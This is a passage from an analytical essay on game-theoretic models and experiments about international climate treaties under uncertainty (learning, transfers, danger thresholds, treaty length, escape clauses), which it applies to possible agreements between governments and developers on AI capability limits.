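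The small loss from partial learning comes from how countries divide abatement, not from membership. Each extra unit of abatement costs more than the last, so a given total is cheaper when spread evenly. Countries abate by different amounts when they know their own values, and happen to spread abatement more evenly when they all expect the average. In the three-country example, having no agreement is worth 30 in total when countries don't know their values and 29 when they do.

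The result depends on what the countries are unsure about. Finus and Pintassilgo also looked at countries that know the benefits but not who will find abatement expensive. Learning then reveals where abatement is cheap. Partial learning beats no learning for any number of countries, and complete learning beats it with eight or more. In *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning for the Success of International Climate Agreements*, Finus and Pintassilgo (2009) treat both the total benefit and its distribution as uncertain, which they consider the realistic case for climate. Partial learning again beats no learning. Complete learning ranks last with fewer than 29 countries and first with 32 or more. I don't expect those exact numbers to hold under different assumptions, but the veil clearly helps most in the special case where the total is certain and only the shares are in doubt.

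Kolstad and Ulph (2011), in *Uncertainty, Learning and Heterogeneity in International Environmental Agreements*, also studied unequal countries, but kept the yes-or-no choice between polluting and abating. Dellink and Finus (2009), in *Uncertainty and Climate Treaties*, cite a manuscript of that work and report the same ranking as for equal countries, with no learning usually best and partial learning usually worst.

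Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Na and Shin's. They argued in 1991 that people tend to block a reform when they cannot tell in advance who will gain from it, even if it would benefit the group as a whole. Suppose ten countries vote on a rule. Four know they will each gain 3. Of the other six, two will gain 3 and four will lose 3, but nobody knows which. The rule is worth 6 in total, and six of the ten will gain. Yet each of the uncertain countries expects to lose 1 on average, so all six vote against it. Uncertainty favors the status quo here because only some of the countries are uncertain and those have worse prospects than the rest, which violates Na and Shin's second premise.

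### Paying the losers to stay

Complete learning lowers the total payoff because the country with little to gain leaves the agreement, but the others could pay it to stay. In the three-country example, the country with the value of 3 gets 36 if everyone joins and would get 22.5 by leaving. It can pay 10.5 to the country with the value of 1 and still have 25.5. All three countries then do at least as well inside the agreement as outside it, and the total returns to 54.

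Finus and Pintassilgo use a general version of this bargain. Each member receives what it would get by leaving, plus a share of the remainder. The scheme works if the members' total payoff covers these exit payoffs. With up to eight countries, it restores the three-member coalition under complete learning. With nine or more, the coalition is larger than it would be behind the veil, and with ten or more, total welfare is also higher.

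Differences between countries become useful once members can pay each other, because they allow a bargain that equal countries can't make. Countries that care little about the harm do little abatement on their own, so they can still make cheap reductions. The countries that care most have already made their own cheap reductions and can gain by paying the others to make theirs.

Fujita (2005), in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, asked when an agreement can keep all countries in. If one departure ends the whole agreement, suitable payments between countries can keep them all in, whether they negotiate before or after learning. If the rest keep cooperating after a departure, four or more countries cannot all be kept in, even behind the veil of uncertainty, because the gain from leaving is too large. Fujita concludes that the timing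 of negotiations makes no significant difference once countries can pay each other.

The models assume that these payments cost nothing to arrange and that everybody knows exactly what each member would get by leaving. Finus and Pintassilgo call this optimistic. A real government would also have a reason to exaggerate how much it would gain by leaving.

### A climate treaty among twelve regions

Dellink and Finus studied the same questions with a model fitted to estimates for the world economy. It has twelve regions, including the United States, China, India, Japan and the European Union, and runs from 2011 to 2110. The damage from warming and the cost of cutting emissions are both uncertain and differ by region. They drew 20,000 sets of values for these and worked out which coalitions would be stable.

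The first two rows below show the share of the possible gain from cooperation that stable treaties achieve, averaged over five versions of the model. The other rows show expected global welfare in the main version, in billions of US dollars.

| | No learning | Partial learning | Complete learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible gain, no transfers | 2.7% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Share of possible gain, with transfers | 26.3% | 38.7% | 63.3% |
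| Welfare with no treaty | 10,428 | 14,703 | 14,703 |
| Welfare with a treaty, no transfers | 10,911 | 15,475 | 15,143 |
| Welfare with a treaty and transfers | 15,386 | 24,343 | 30,796 |
| Welfare with full cooperation | 29,491 | 43,348 | 43,348 |

The veil does help the treaty here. Without transfers, complete learning cuts the share of the gain that a treaty achieves from 2.7% to 1.2%. But the treaty achieves so little in either case that this loss hardly matters. Regions that know their own costs and damages choose better policies even when they act alone, and they end up much better off than regions that have a treaty but lack this knowledge. With transfers, complete learning is best on both measures, and it even gives a better outcome than full cooperation among regions that know nothing.

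Doubling the uncertainty about which regions suffer most makes informed treaties worse if there are no transfers, but better if there are. With this doubled uncertainty, complete learning and transfers, the coalition that is most often stable includes all twelve regions, though it is stable in only about 22% of the draws.

Dellink and Finus warn that some of their inputs, especially the regional benefits, are "guesstimates". In their model, the concentration of carbon dioxide in 2110 under full cooperation is about 3.5% lower if the regions never learn than if they do, because regions that don't learn cut emissions, on average, by more than is worthwhile. Anyone who thinks the model understates the damage from warming might therefore prefer that the regions not learn.

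### Is anyone behind the veil on AI?

The second premise is that the parties expect equal shares. If the United States leads China by some months and both governments know it, they do not expect equal shares from an agreement that freezes capability next year. The leader would give up more than the follower under a cap that both could reach, because it would lose its lead.

Governments are less sure who will gain or lose from a long treaty, because the lead in AI could change hands while it is in force. If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, a lead of a few months might grow until it cannot be reversed, and both sides could learn most of what they need to know from today's ranking. If followers can easily copy the leader or catch up, today's ranking is a much weaker guide. A government that expects an irreversible lead is not negotiating under a veil of uncertainty,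 even if that expectation turns out to be wrong.

It may be harder to predict which countries AI will harm than which will lead in it. Nobody can say with much confidence which country would suffer most from an AI-assisted epidemic or a system that escapes control, so rules aimed at those dangers seem better candidates for early agreement than limits on capability in general. Kolstad and Ulph describe earlier two-country models of emissions that show what might happen if countries learned how much they would each suffer. With no treaty in place, the country that learns it will suffer little emits more, the one that will suffer a lot cuts back, and each then goes further in response to the other. Together, the two countries can end up worse off than if neither had learned anything. A government that found itself relatively safe from an AI danger could respond as the less vulnerable country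 does in these models.

Unequal shares are less likely to break an agreement when it has only two parties. In the model with continuous abatement, two governments both stay in an agreement as long as each receives at least about 41% of the total benefit of restraint. Cooperation ends if either leaves, so a government that leaves loses a lot. With three countries, each needed at least an equal share. Two governments could therefore know a fair amount about who will gain more and still keep their agreement, and with payments between them they could keep it under any split of the benefit.

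The payments would be awkward, however, because the leader has the most to give up. The follower would have to compensate it, and it is hard to picture Beijing paying Washington to slow down. Money might not be enough if the leader thinks its security is at stake. Advanced chips would go the wrong way, from the leader to the follower, and would help the follower catch up. A more plausible form of compensation is an unequal limit that lets the leader keep part of its lead, if the follower can be persuaded that the alternative is worse. Bessent's remark that Washington can talk to China because it is ahead suggests that American officials expect terms of this kind.

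### Ignorance in a race

The climate models leave out the prize for coming first, which is central to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly set capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and something in between if a rival wins safely, depending on how much the teams dislike each other.

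Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race between two teams that regard a rival's victory as no better than a disaster, with capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose a safety level of ½, and the chance of disaster is one half. If both know both capabilities, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead, because the other team could overtake a more cautious leader by dropping all precautions. The lead averages ⅓, so the chance of disaster rises to two thirds. They concluded that information about capabilities tends to make a race more dangerous, which is the veil argument applied to a race without a treaty.

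Ignorance does not always make these races safer. In a quarter of them the lead is more than ½, and the race is then safer if the teams know this. Ignorance also gives little protection when teams expect a close finish. If capabilities lie between 0 and 0.2, each team chooses a safety level of just 0.1 even when it knows nothing about its position, because giving up a little safety greatly improves its odds of winning.

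Expecting equal odds can therefore lead governments to race as well as to sign a treaty. Suppose two governments can either sign a treaty worth 0 to each or race. A race has a 10% chance of a disaster in which each loses 20. Otherwise, the winner gains 10 and the loser loses 10. At even odds, each expects to lose 2 by racing, so they sign. But if the winner gains 20 and the loser still loses 10, each expects to gain 2.5, so they race, although the rest of the world would also suffer the disaster and would get no share of the prize. Overconfidence can also lead them to race, even when the prize is only 10. If each government thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects to gain 1.6 by racing. At least one of them must be wrong, but both can keep believing their estimates because the veil hides who would win.

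Learning who is likely to win would not necessarily save the treaty. If both governments learn that one has a 90% chance of winning the original race, the leader expects to gain 5.2 from racing and refuses to sign, while the follower expects to lose 9.2. A payment of between 5.2 and 9.2 from the follower to the leader would leave both better off than racing, if they could find something to pay with.

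## Not knowing where the danger begins: threshold experiments

In the models discussed so far, harm grows a little with every unit of pollution. If harm begins abruptly at a danger threshold, countries have a much stronger reason to do their share, but only if they know fairly precisely where the threshold lies. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, showed that fear of a known threshold can sustain a climate treaty. This effect usually disappears when the threshold's location is uncertain, but it survives uncertainty about how severe the catastrophe would be.

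### Why a known threshold helps

Game theorists call the free-riding problem in the earlier models a prisoners' dilemma. In a coordination game, a country wants to do its share as long as it expects the others to do theirs.

Barrett starts from a game that Milinski and colleagues ran with students in 2008. Six players receive €40 each and can pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120, they keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, each player has a 90% chance of losing it. A player who expects the other five to pay €20 each should do the same, because that leaves €20 for certain, while paying nothing leaves a 10% chance of keeping €40, worth €4 on average. But if nobody else pays, a contribution is wasted.

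Only five of the ten groups reached €120. Barrett attributes the failures mainly to a rule against communicating, and argues that a treaty would solve the problem. Suppose all six players sign and one then leaves. The other five can pay €84 between them and stop, keeping €23.20 each. The player who left must pay the missing €36 or face the likely loss, and ends up with about €4 either way. That player would have kept €20 inside the treaty, so staying is better. In the coalition model, by contrast, a country could leave a large coalition and still benefit from the others' efforts without contributing.

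Barrett's full model also includes gradual warming, which makes leaving the treaty a little more attractive because other countries' cuts still protect the leaver from part of the damage. A treaty can keep every country in if the loss from crossing the threshold is large enough relative to the cost of avoiding it; otherwise, the countries still face a prisoners' dilemma.

Risk-neutral countries that don't know how large the loss would be act on its average. The full coalition is stable at any average loss above the minimum, so uncertainty about severity doesn't change the result. Barrett's example is the Millennium Bug, where everyone knew when computers might fail but nobody knew how bad the failures would be.

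When the threshold's location is uncertain, a country that does slightly less than its share makes catastrophe slightly more likely rather than certain. The saving may well be worth that small risk to the country, and every other country can make the same calculation. Barrett found that this uncertainty can make it best for the group to do more, as a margin of safety, yet lead its members to do less. The exact shape of the probability distribution matters little, even if it includes a fair chance of extreme values.

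### How much uncertainty is too much

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how narrow the range of possible danger thresholds must be for cooperation to hold. In their game, ten players buy poker chips, which stand for cuts in emissions. Each player can buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each. Each player receives €0.05 for every chip bought by anyone in the group. If the group buys fewer chips than the threshold requires, each player loses €15.

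The cheap chips alone can never reach the threshold in the versions they tested with a narrow range, so the outcome depends on the expensive ones. Let c be the cost of an expensive chip, b the return it brings to its buyer, X the loss to each player and R the width of the range in which the threshold lies, with every value in it equally likely. Suppose the players have together bought enough chips to be safe even if the threshold is at the very top of the range. A player who now holds back one expensive chip saves c − b. The chance of catastrophe rises by 1/R, at an expected cost to that player of X/R. Holding back does not pay if X/R is at least c − b, which means

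R ≤ X/(c − b)

With X = 15, c = 1 and b = 0.05, the dividing line is a threshold range of 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, holding back a chip saves €0.95 and costs €1.50 in added risk, so players who trust each other should buy all 155. If it lies between 140 and 160, the added risk costs only €0.75, so each player does better by holding back, and the theory predicts that nobody will buy any chips.

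The group would still gain from full safety even when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. An expensive chip costs €1, returns €0.50 to the ten players together and cuts their combined expected loss by €1.50. If everyone bought every chip, each player would end with €30 (including a €20 reserve that nobody could spend on chips), compared with €16 if nobody bought any.

Barrett and Dannenberg kept the loss, X, at €15 throughout, but in their formula the dividing line rises in proportion to X. If X doubles to €30, the line doubles to about 31.6, and a range of 135 to 165 becomes narrow enough for cooperation. So severity does matter to a group that is unsure of the location, because the group can tolerate more uncertainty when the catastrophe is worse.

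The same test can be applied to an example in Barrett's 2013 paper with 20 countries, where each country's successive units of abatement cost 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each unit returns 1 to every country. If the threshold is known to be 600 units, avoiding it is worthwhile for the group when each country would lose at least 50, and a country will do its share when it would lose at least 421. If the threshold is somewhere between 550 and 650, the group's figure rises only to 78. But each country must now abate 32.5 units, and the last of them costs it about 31.5 more than it returns while cutting the risk by one hundredth. A country therefore needs to fear a loss of at least 3,150. (Barrett prints 9,923, which seems too high by this test, but either figure is far above 78.)

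### Five hundred students and a spinning wheel

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the prediction on 500 students at the University of Magdeburg. They formed ten groups of ten for each of five versions of the game, all with an expected threshold of 150 chips. After five practice rounds with changing partners, each player proposed a nonbinding target for the group and made a nonbinding pledge of a personal contribution. The players saw each other's pledges, bought their chips, and then watched a computerized wheel determine the threshold.

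| Possible thresholds | Width of range | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 for certain, the rest with a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | none | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | none | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | none for certain, one with a chance of 7% | 18% |

The results changed sharply between a width of 10 and a width of 20, as the formula predicts. Ten groups per version is a small sample, but the difference between the two narrowest versions and the other three is far too large to be due to chance. Beyond the dividing line, many players kept buying the cheap chips, which was generous but did not bring the group near the threshold. With a range of 100 to 200, most players bought either ten chips or none.

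In a questionnaire after the game, players in the two narrowest versions mostly said they had pledged to show what they intended to do, while players in the other versions mostly said they had pledged to get others to contribute. This is some reason not to read much into voluntary promises on AI while nobody knows where the danger starts, since a promise may be meant to influence others and contain little information about the party making it.

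An earlier experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), directly compared uncertainty about the size of the loss with uncertainty about the location of the threshold. Collective action collapsed when the location was uncertain, but uncertainty about the size of the loss had no effect. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) report in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* that, in another of Barrett and Dannenberg's studies, groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperated more than groups facing none. Telling negotiators that a danger threshold exists somewhere may therefore help, though in these games it was rarely enough.

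Other experiments are less discouraging. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) cites work by McBride in which uncertainty reduced contributions when the group had little at stake but could raise them when it had a lot, and work by Kotani and colleagues in which moderate uncertainty helped. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* found no effect of uncertainty on contributions in a game where players' contributions add up, as in Barrett and Dannenberg's. The collapse in their game is a reliable result for its particular stakes, which also put the dividing line somewhere between widths of 10 and 20.

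### Odds that nobody knows

Players in these games knew the possible thresholds and how likely each one was. Economists call this situation "risk" and use "ambiguity" when the odds are unknown. The danger threshold for AI is a case of ambiguity, since nobody has well-founded odds for where it lies, whether in capability or in training compute.

In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) compared thresholds that were certain, risky or ambiguous, with 60 students in each version. Like Milinski's team, they used groups of six, €40 per player and ten rounds. A group that missed the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money. Players could make non-binding proposals for the group's total before the first and sixth rounds. In the certain version, the threshold was €120. In the risky version, the threshold was equally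 likely to be any multiple of €20 from €0 to €240.

To create ambiguity, the experimenters sent one student into another room with a blank grid and asked them to distribute 52 balls over it however they liked. The student did not know what the balls were for. The distribution set the odds for the 13 possible thresholds, and a volunteer drew one ball at the end. Nobody, including the experimenters, knew the odds during the game. This matters because people react differently to ambiguity if they think someone else knows more.

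All the groups that knew the threshold for certain reached it. Uncertainty about the threshold made contributions lower and more erratic, and ambiguity (unknown probabilities) did more damage than risk (known probabilities). Groups coped better when members made credible commitments early.

A low success rate under risk is a poor measure of failed cooperation in this game. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that groups facing a risky threshold had about a 42% chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 100% for groups facing a certain one. But the best total for a group under risk was only €100, which gives a 46% chance, because covering the highest thresholds would have used up the money the players were trying to protect. The groups paid €101.40 on average, which is roughly what a well-run group should have paid and far more than the €40 at most expected from self-interested players. The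 fall from 100% to 42% therefore comes mainly from the problem being harder, with free-riding playing a small part.

Governments in a similar position might rationally accept some chance of disaster if eliminating the remaining risk would mean giving up nearly everything they hoped to save. Accepting that chance is much harder to defend when they could eliminate it with little sacrifice.

### Warnings that arrive halfway

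Research can narrow the range as the parties approach a threshold, so Hurlstone and colleagues tested what happens when better information arrives partway through a game. They had 240 participants from the University of Western Australia play in 40 groups of six, under nearly the same rules as Dannenberg's groups but with dollars instead of euros. Before rounds 1 and 6, the participants made proposals for the group and pledges for themselves.

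Thirty groups began knowing only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. After the fifth round, ten of these groups received an unexpected warning that it lay between $84 and $156, and another ten that it lay between $108 and $132. The remaining ten heard nothing new. Ten other groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120.

| What the group knew | Average total paid | Chance of avoiding the loss |
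|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119.00 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101.40 | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109.40 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124.20 | 61% |

The wider warning had no measurable effect, but the narrower one raised second-half contributions to about the level of the groups that had known the threshold from the start, so a group that starts badly informed can still change course. These groups' chance of avoiding the loss rose from 42% to 61%, but the increase was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with ten groups in each version.

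Even after the narrower warning, only two groups in ten paid the $132 that would have made them safe. Most aimed for about $120, which left them with an even chance of disaster. If each player had paid $22 instead of $20, a player's expected payout would have risen from $11 to a certain $18. Barrett and Dannenberg's formula may explain why so few groups did this. A player with $18 left stands to lose 90% of it, or $16.20, so the range would have to be no wider than about $16 to remove each player's reason to pay a little less. After the warning, it was still $24.

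Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may need to fall to between 30% and 10% of the threshold's value before people act. I would not carry those percentages over to AI or any other danger, because the dividing line depends on what each party stands to lose and what it saves by holding back, not on the size of the threshold. A range of 10% around a danger could be narrow enough if crossing it would be ruinous, but far too wide if restraint meant giving up a lot.

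A warning can also reveal that the threshold is closer than everyone thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, with 750 adults recruited online, in 150 groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens and could again pay 0, 2 or 4 per round, and a closer threshold meant that the group had to pay more to avoid it. Fifty groups began with a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens and learned halfway through that it was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155.

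These groups paid much more in the second half, but only 28% of those with the wider warning and 36% of those with the narrower one reached 150 tokens. Among groups that had faced a threshold between 100 and 200 from the start, 28% did. By halfway, a group on course to pay 120 tokens in total has paid 60, and the rules let it pay at most 100 more. To reach 150, its members must pay nearly the maximum in every remaining round. Lack of time therefore explains part of the failure.

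Groups that knew the threshold from the start did not always reach it either. All of them paid enough when it was 100 tokens, but only 64% did when it was 150. A player who pays a fair share keeps 20 tokens in the first case and 10 in the second, while one who lets the group fail keeps 4 in both. A higher cost of staying safe leaves players with less to protect, which makes it easier to gamble that others will make up a shortfall.

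The pledges players made halfway through the game were a good guide to what they eventually paid, unlike those they made at the start. Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that countries should have to submit new commitments whenever an early warning arrives. The same requirement would make sense in an AI agreement, where pledges could become outdated within months.

### When one developer can cross alone

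Countries would cross a climate threshold through their combined emissions, so if one country does too little to cut them, another can make up for it by doing more. An AI danger threshold may work differently. If the danger begins with the first system that has a particular capability, one developer can cross the threshold alone, and restraint by the others will not undo it.

In this invented example, only the loss of 15 comes from Barrett and Dannenberg. Several developers each decide whether to train a model above a certain level. A developer that does so gains 1. If one or more cross that level and it turns out to be beyond the danger threshold, every developer loses 15. A developer that expects the others to hold back should hold back too if the chance of harm is greater than 1/15, or about 6.7%. But if any other developer crosses, holding back no longer reduces the chance of harm and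 only gives up the gain of 1.

Suppose the chance of harm is 10%, so that a developer crossing alone gains 1 but faces an expected harm of 1.5. With one rival that is 95% likely to hold back, restraint is clearly the better choice. With nine such rivals, the chance that all nine hold back is only about 63%. The expected harm from crossing falls to 0.63 × 1.5, or about 0.95, which is less than the gain. Each of the ten developers could therefore be almost sure that any given rival will hold back and still decide to cross. This supports the earlier argument that restraint is easier between two governments than among many companies.

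*One bad apple spoils the barrel* reports the closest experiment to this case. It compares a game in which contributions add up with a "weakest link" game, in which nobody can compensate for one player's low contribution. Uncertainty about the threshold was particularly damaging in the weakest-link game. Non-binding pledges helped in both games, but more in the weakest-link game. A pledge is more useful when everyone would like to cooperate and mainly fears that somebody else will not.

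Some AI dangers are closer to emissions. If each powerful model has a separate chance of escaping control, or if the risk of misuse grows with the number of models available, then every crossing adds to the danger. Suppose there are ten developers and each crossing carries a 3% chance of harm. Each developer expects to gain 1 and lose 0.45 by crossing, so it crosses, even though its decision adds 4.5 to the expected losses of the ten together. This is the ordinary prisoners' dilemma again, and better trust between developers would not solve it.

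Developers also advance in steps, and may learn something from each one. Suppose a developer gains 1 from every step and knows that the danger threshold is equally likely to lie at any of the next 20. The first step carries a risk of 1/20, and the developer takes it because a step is worth taking while its risk is below 1/15. If nothing goes wrong, 19 possible places remain and the risk of the next step rises to 1/19. After five safe steps, 15 places remain and the risk reaches 1/15, so the developer gains nothing by continuing. Together, the five steps carried a 25% chance of disaster, though each looked acceptable when it was taken. If the range had been 15 steps or fewer, the developer would have had no reason to start.

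That developer stops only because any harm would have appeared at once. If harm takes a year to appear, five apparently safe steps prove very little, and the developer has no reason to become more careful. Its rivals have even less reason to pause, because catching up to a level someone else already reached adds no new danger in this example. The early-warning experiments leave out this problem because the experimenters tell the players where the threshold is.

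### Students, governments and penalties

A student in Magdeburg with €15 at risk is an imperfect substitute for a government. Governments have advisers, voters and years in which to negotiate, and their losses are not comparable to a smaller payout. The players were also equally rich, faced equal losses and, in the repeated games, saw after each round exactly what everyone had paid. AI developers have none of these advantages, which probably makes cooperation harder. Governments can, however, write treaties with penalties, an advantage over the players, who could only talk and pay.

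The experiments are a better guide to which situations make a threshold easier to avoid than to how large the effect is. Students in Germany, people on an Australian campus and adults recruited online all found a threshold easier to avoid when its location was certain, at least when the threshold was demanding. In Barrett and Dannenberg's single-round game, wide uncertainty made catastrophe almost certain, while groups in the ten-round games still had about a 40% chance of avoiding it. Repetition may have helped, because players could see others contributing and respond, but the stakes and the ranges also differed. Hurlstone and colleagues warn that it is extremely difficult to match the numbers in such games to the real climate problem. Nobody has tried to do the same for AI with defensible figures.

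Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that fear of crossing the threshold deters countries well enough when uncertainty about its location is small, but that countries need to enforce restraint themselves when the uncertainty is large. They recommend something like the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty. More research would help only if it reduced the uncertainty enough, and the best evidence tends to come when a threshold is already close.

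In his 2013 paper, Barrett joked that a Doomsday Machine, programmed to cause a catastrophe at a fixed concentration of greenhouse gases, would solve the problem. A penalty for crossing an agreed threshold would do the same with less harm, because the parties know exactly where that threshold is even though they may not know where the danger begins. In the invented example, suppose the chance of harm is 1/20, so that crossing alone brings a developer a gain of 1 and an expected loss of 0.75. Any certain penalty above 0.25 would then deter it. If the others would notice only half of all crossings, the penalty must be above 0.5. If the developer expects a rival to cross anyway, the danger no longer gives it any reason to stop, so the penalty must outweigh the whole gain. It must then be more than 1 if detection is certain, and more than 2 if only half of crossings are detected.

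## Binding the parties while leaving room to revise

A penalty can hold the parties to an agreed threshold even if they have set it too high or too low. If they can't revise the threshold when new evidence arrives, the treaty may stop protecting them, or one of them may break it. But the treaty won't bind anyone if each member can rewrite it whenever it likes.

Treaty drafters have tried several ways to keep a binding treaty flexible. They can give it an expiry date, sell temporary exemptions, let members change the limits by vote, or allow a member to leave after giving notice. In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, Helfer (2013) compares such clauses to insurance policies, because they let a state join without relying entirely on its forecast of the benefits.

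### Treaties with an expiry date

Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, asked when states should sign a treaty for a limited period and then renegotiate it. Her model has two risk-averse states that do not know how the gains from a treaty will be divided and can learn this only from experience under it. They choose between one treaty covering two periods and two one-period treaties with a renegotiation in between.

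Whether renegotiating is worthwhile depends on how unevenly a treaty's gains are split and how much of them renegotiating uses up. In an invented example, a treaty is worth 20 units per period to two states together. One state will get 16 and the other 4, but neither knows which, so each expects 10. To represent risk aversion, let each state value a gain at its square root, so that each further unit counts for less. An even chance of 16 or 4 is then worth (4 + 2)/2 = 3, the same as a certain gain of 9. If the states restore an even split after the first period, each gets 10 in the second. Renegotiating is therefore worthwhile if it uses up less than 1 unit of each state's gain. If the original split were 12 and 8, that limit would fall to about 0.1.

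Greater uncertainty about the division thus favors a short treaty, but what Koremenos calls noise works against one. Outcomes also depend on factors unrelated to the treaty, so the states may misread their first period. In the example, if the results indicate the real winner only three times in four, the states will sometimes compensate the wrong side, and even the best adjustment is worth less than 0.2 to each.

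Her main case is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, with regular review conferences. States without nuclear weapons did not know how the treaty would affect their security or their access to civilian nuclear technology, and some feared that it would obstruct European integration. Experience settled some of these questions, and completely settled the one about European integration. Potter notes in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* that the members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. States that wanted faster disarmament lost leverage as a result, because they could no longer threaten to withhold renewal.

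Koremenos later tested her theory on a random sample of agreements in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*. She found that states limit an agreement's duration more often when uncertainty is high and when they are more averse to risk, and less often when doing so is burdensome.

In her model, states renegotiate in light of what they have learned, but the model leaves out changes in their bargaining power, which would matter a great deal for AI. If Washington and Beijing signed a two-year agreement now, either could have a much larger or smaller lead when it expired, and the side that had moved ahead would want better terms. Two years without a catastrophe would also be hard to interpret, because the treaty might have worked or the danger might never have been close.

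### Paying to break a rule

An escape clause allows a state to suspend a promise for a while without breaking the treaty. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, studied such clauses in trade agreements, where a government may come under sudden pressure to protect an industry from imports. In their model, two countries first bargain over what a country must give up to use the clause, then set their trade barriers in each period without knowing how strong future pressure will be.

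The price of using an escape clause has to fall within a certain range. Suppose the future of a trade agreement is worth 20 to a government, and raising tariffs for a year gains it 1 in an ordinary year and 30 in a crisis. Without an escape clause, the government keeps its promise in ordinary years and destroys the agreement in the first crisis. If a one-year exemption costs less than 1, the government will buy one every year. If it costs more than 20, the government will abandon the agreement in a crisis rather than pay. At any price between 1 and 20, the government buys an exemption only in a crisis and then returns to the agreement.

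Trade law offers some support for this. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that used the escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or accept equivalent retaliation. It could avoid compensating them by accusing them of dumping, meaning selling at unfairly low prices. Rosendorff and Milner cite economists who call the anti-dumping rules a "poor man's" escape clause. They expect governments to use less burdensome exemptions more often.

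They also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. James Fearon had pointed out that states bargain harder over terms they expect to live with for a long time, so making a treaty more durable can delay agreement. A state that knows it can buy some relief later has less reason to hold out now.

Escape clauses fit AI badly because an escape would rarely be temporary. A government can remove an emergency tariff after a year, but a developer that trains a model above the limit during an emergency still has the model afterwards. The penalty for escaping would have to offset that lasting advantage, unless inspectors could confirm that the developer had deleted every copy of the model. Emergencies would also spread between states, since one state's escape might be the emergency that leads its rival to escape too. Rosendorff and Milner assume that pressure arises independently in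 each country, though they say that relaxing this assumption would not change their main result.

### What states do before the next round

Frequent renegotiation also creates a problem before talks begin. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) models countries that emit greenhouse gases and invest in clean technology. Their treaties limit emissions but leave investment to each country. A country that has built windmills can cut emissions cheaply, so the others ask it to cut more in the next negotiation. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

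Suppose two countries will soon divide a fixed emissions allowance so that both end up with the same amount of energy. If one builds a windmill that yields 1 unit of energy, half a unit of its share of the allowance will go to the other country. The builder keeps only 0.5 units of the gain, so a windmill that costs 0.6 is a bad investment for it, even though the two countries together would gain 0.4. With ten countries, the builder would keep only a tenth of the energy. Harstad quotes a 2008 newspaper report in which countries seeking concessions complained that nations like Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy.

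Countries may invest even less in windmills before a negotiation than they would if no treaty were coming, because they expect the treaty to reduce the harm that the windmills would have helped prevent. Harstad shows that a series of short-term treaties can therefore leave everyone worse off than having none. The countries negotiate anyway because, once they have made their investments, a deal benefits all of them.

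If the treaty fixes allowances for many years, the builder keeps the full unit of energy until the next negotiation approaches. This is a reason to make treaties long, and to set stricter limits when a treaty is short or about to expire, because a tight limit gives countries a reason to invest. Uncertainty is a reason to make treaties shorter. Suppose the harm from a stock of gas G is (c/2)G², where c measures how steeply the harm rises. If an unpredictable shock with variance σ² is added to the stock after countries have fixed their emissions, the expected harm increases by cσ²/2. Committing in advance therefore adds four times as much expected harm when the shocks are twice as large. The best length for a treaty is shorter when the shocks are large and longer when the hold-up problem is severe.

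Harstad prefers limits that never expire. The old limits stay in force until the parties agree on new ones, as in trade agreements. A country that has invested can live with the old limits and wait for a good offer, while one that has not needs a deal badly. If the old limits are strict enough, every country invests the amount that is best for all of them, and they then relax the limits together. Harstad points out that this could look like weakness from the outside, because the countries keep making tough promises and then allowing themselves to emit more.

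In an AI treaty, the investment at risk might be safety research or equipment for checking what a data center is doing. If a state paid for these early, the others could ask it to accept stricter limits because it could now meet them more easily. States might also invest too much in the wrong things. If negotiators base the next limits on what each side already has, both sides have a reason to build as many data centers as they can before the talks. Harstad discusses a similar case, in which a treaty may have to restrict investment in drilling technology as well as emissions.

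### How a treaty's length affects who joins

Battaglini and Harstad (2016) argue in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* that the hold-up problem can also be useful. When a treaty's length is fixed, coalitions in their model have at most three members, as in the simpler models. This limit no longer holds when the members choose the length themselves.

Suppose everybody expects a coalition of 20 and one country stays out. The other 19 can sign a long treaty without it, or sign a short one and wait for it to return. If they sign a short one, they invest little before the next round and so emit more, which also hurts the country that stayed out. The prospect of a short treaty therefore makes free-riding less attractive.

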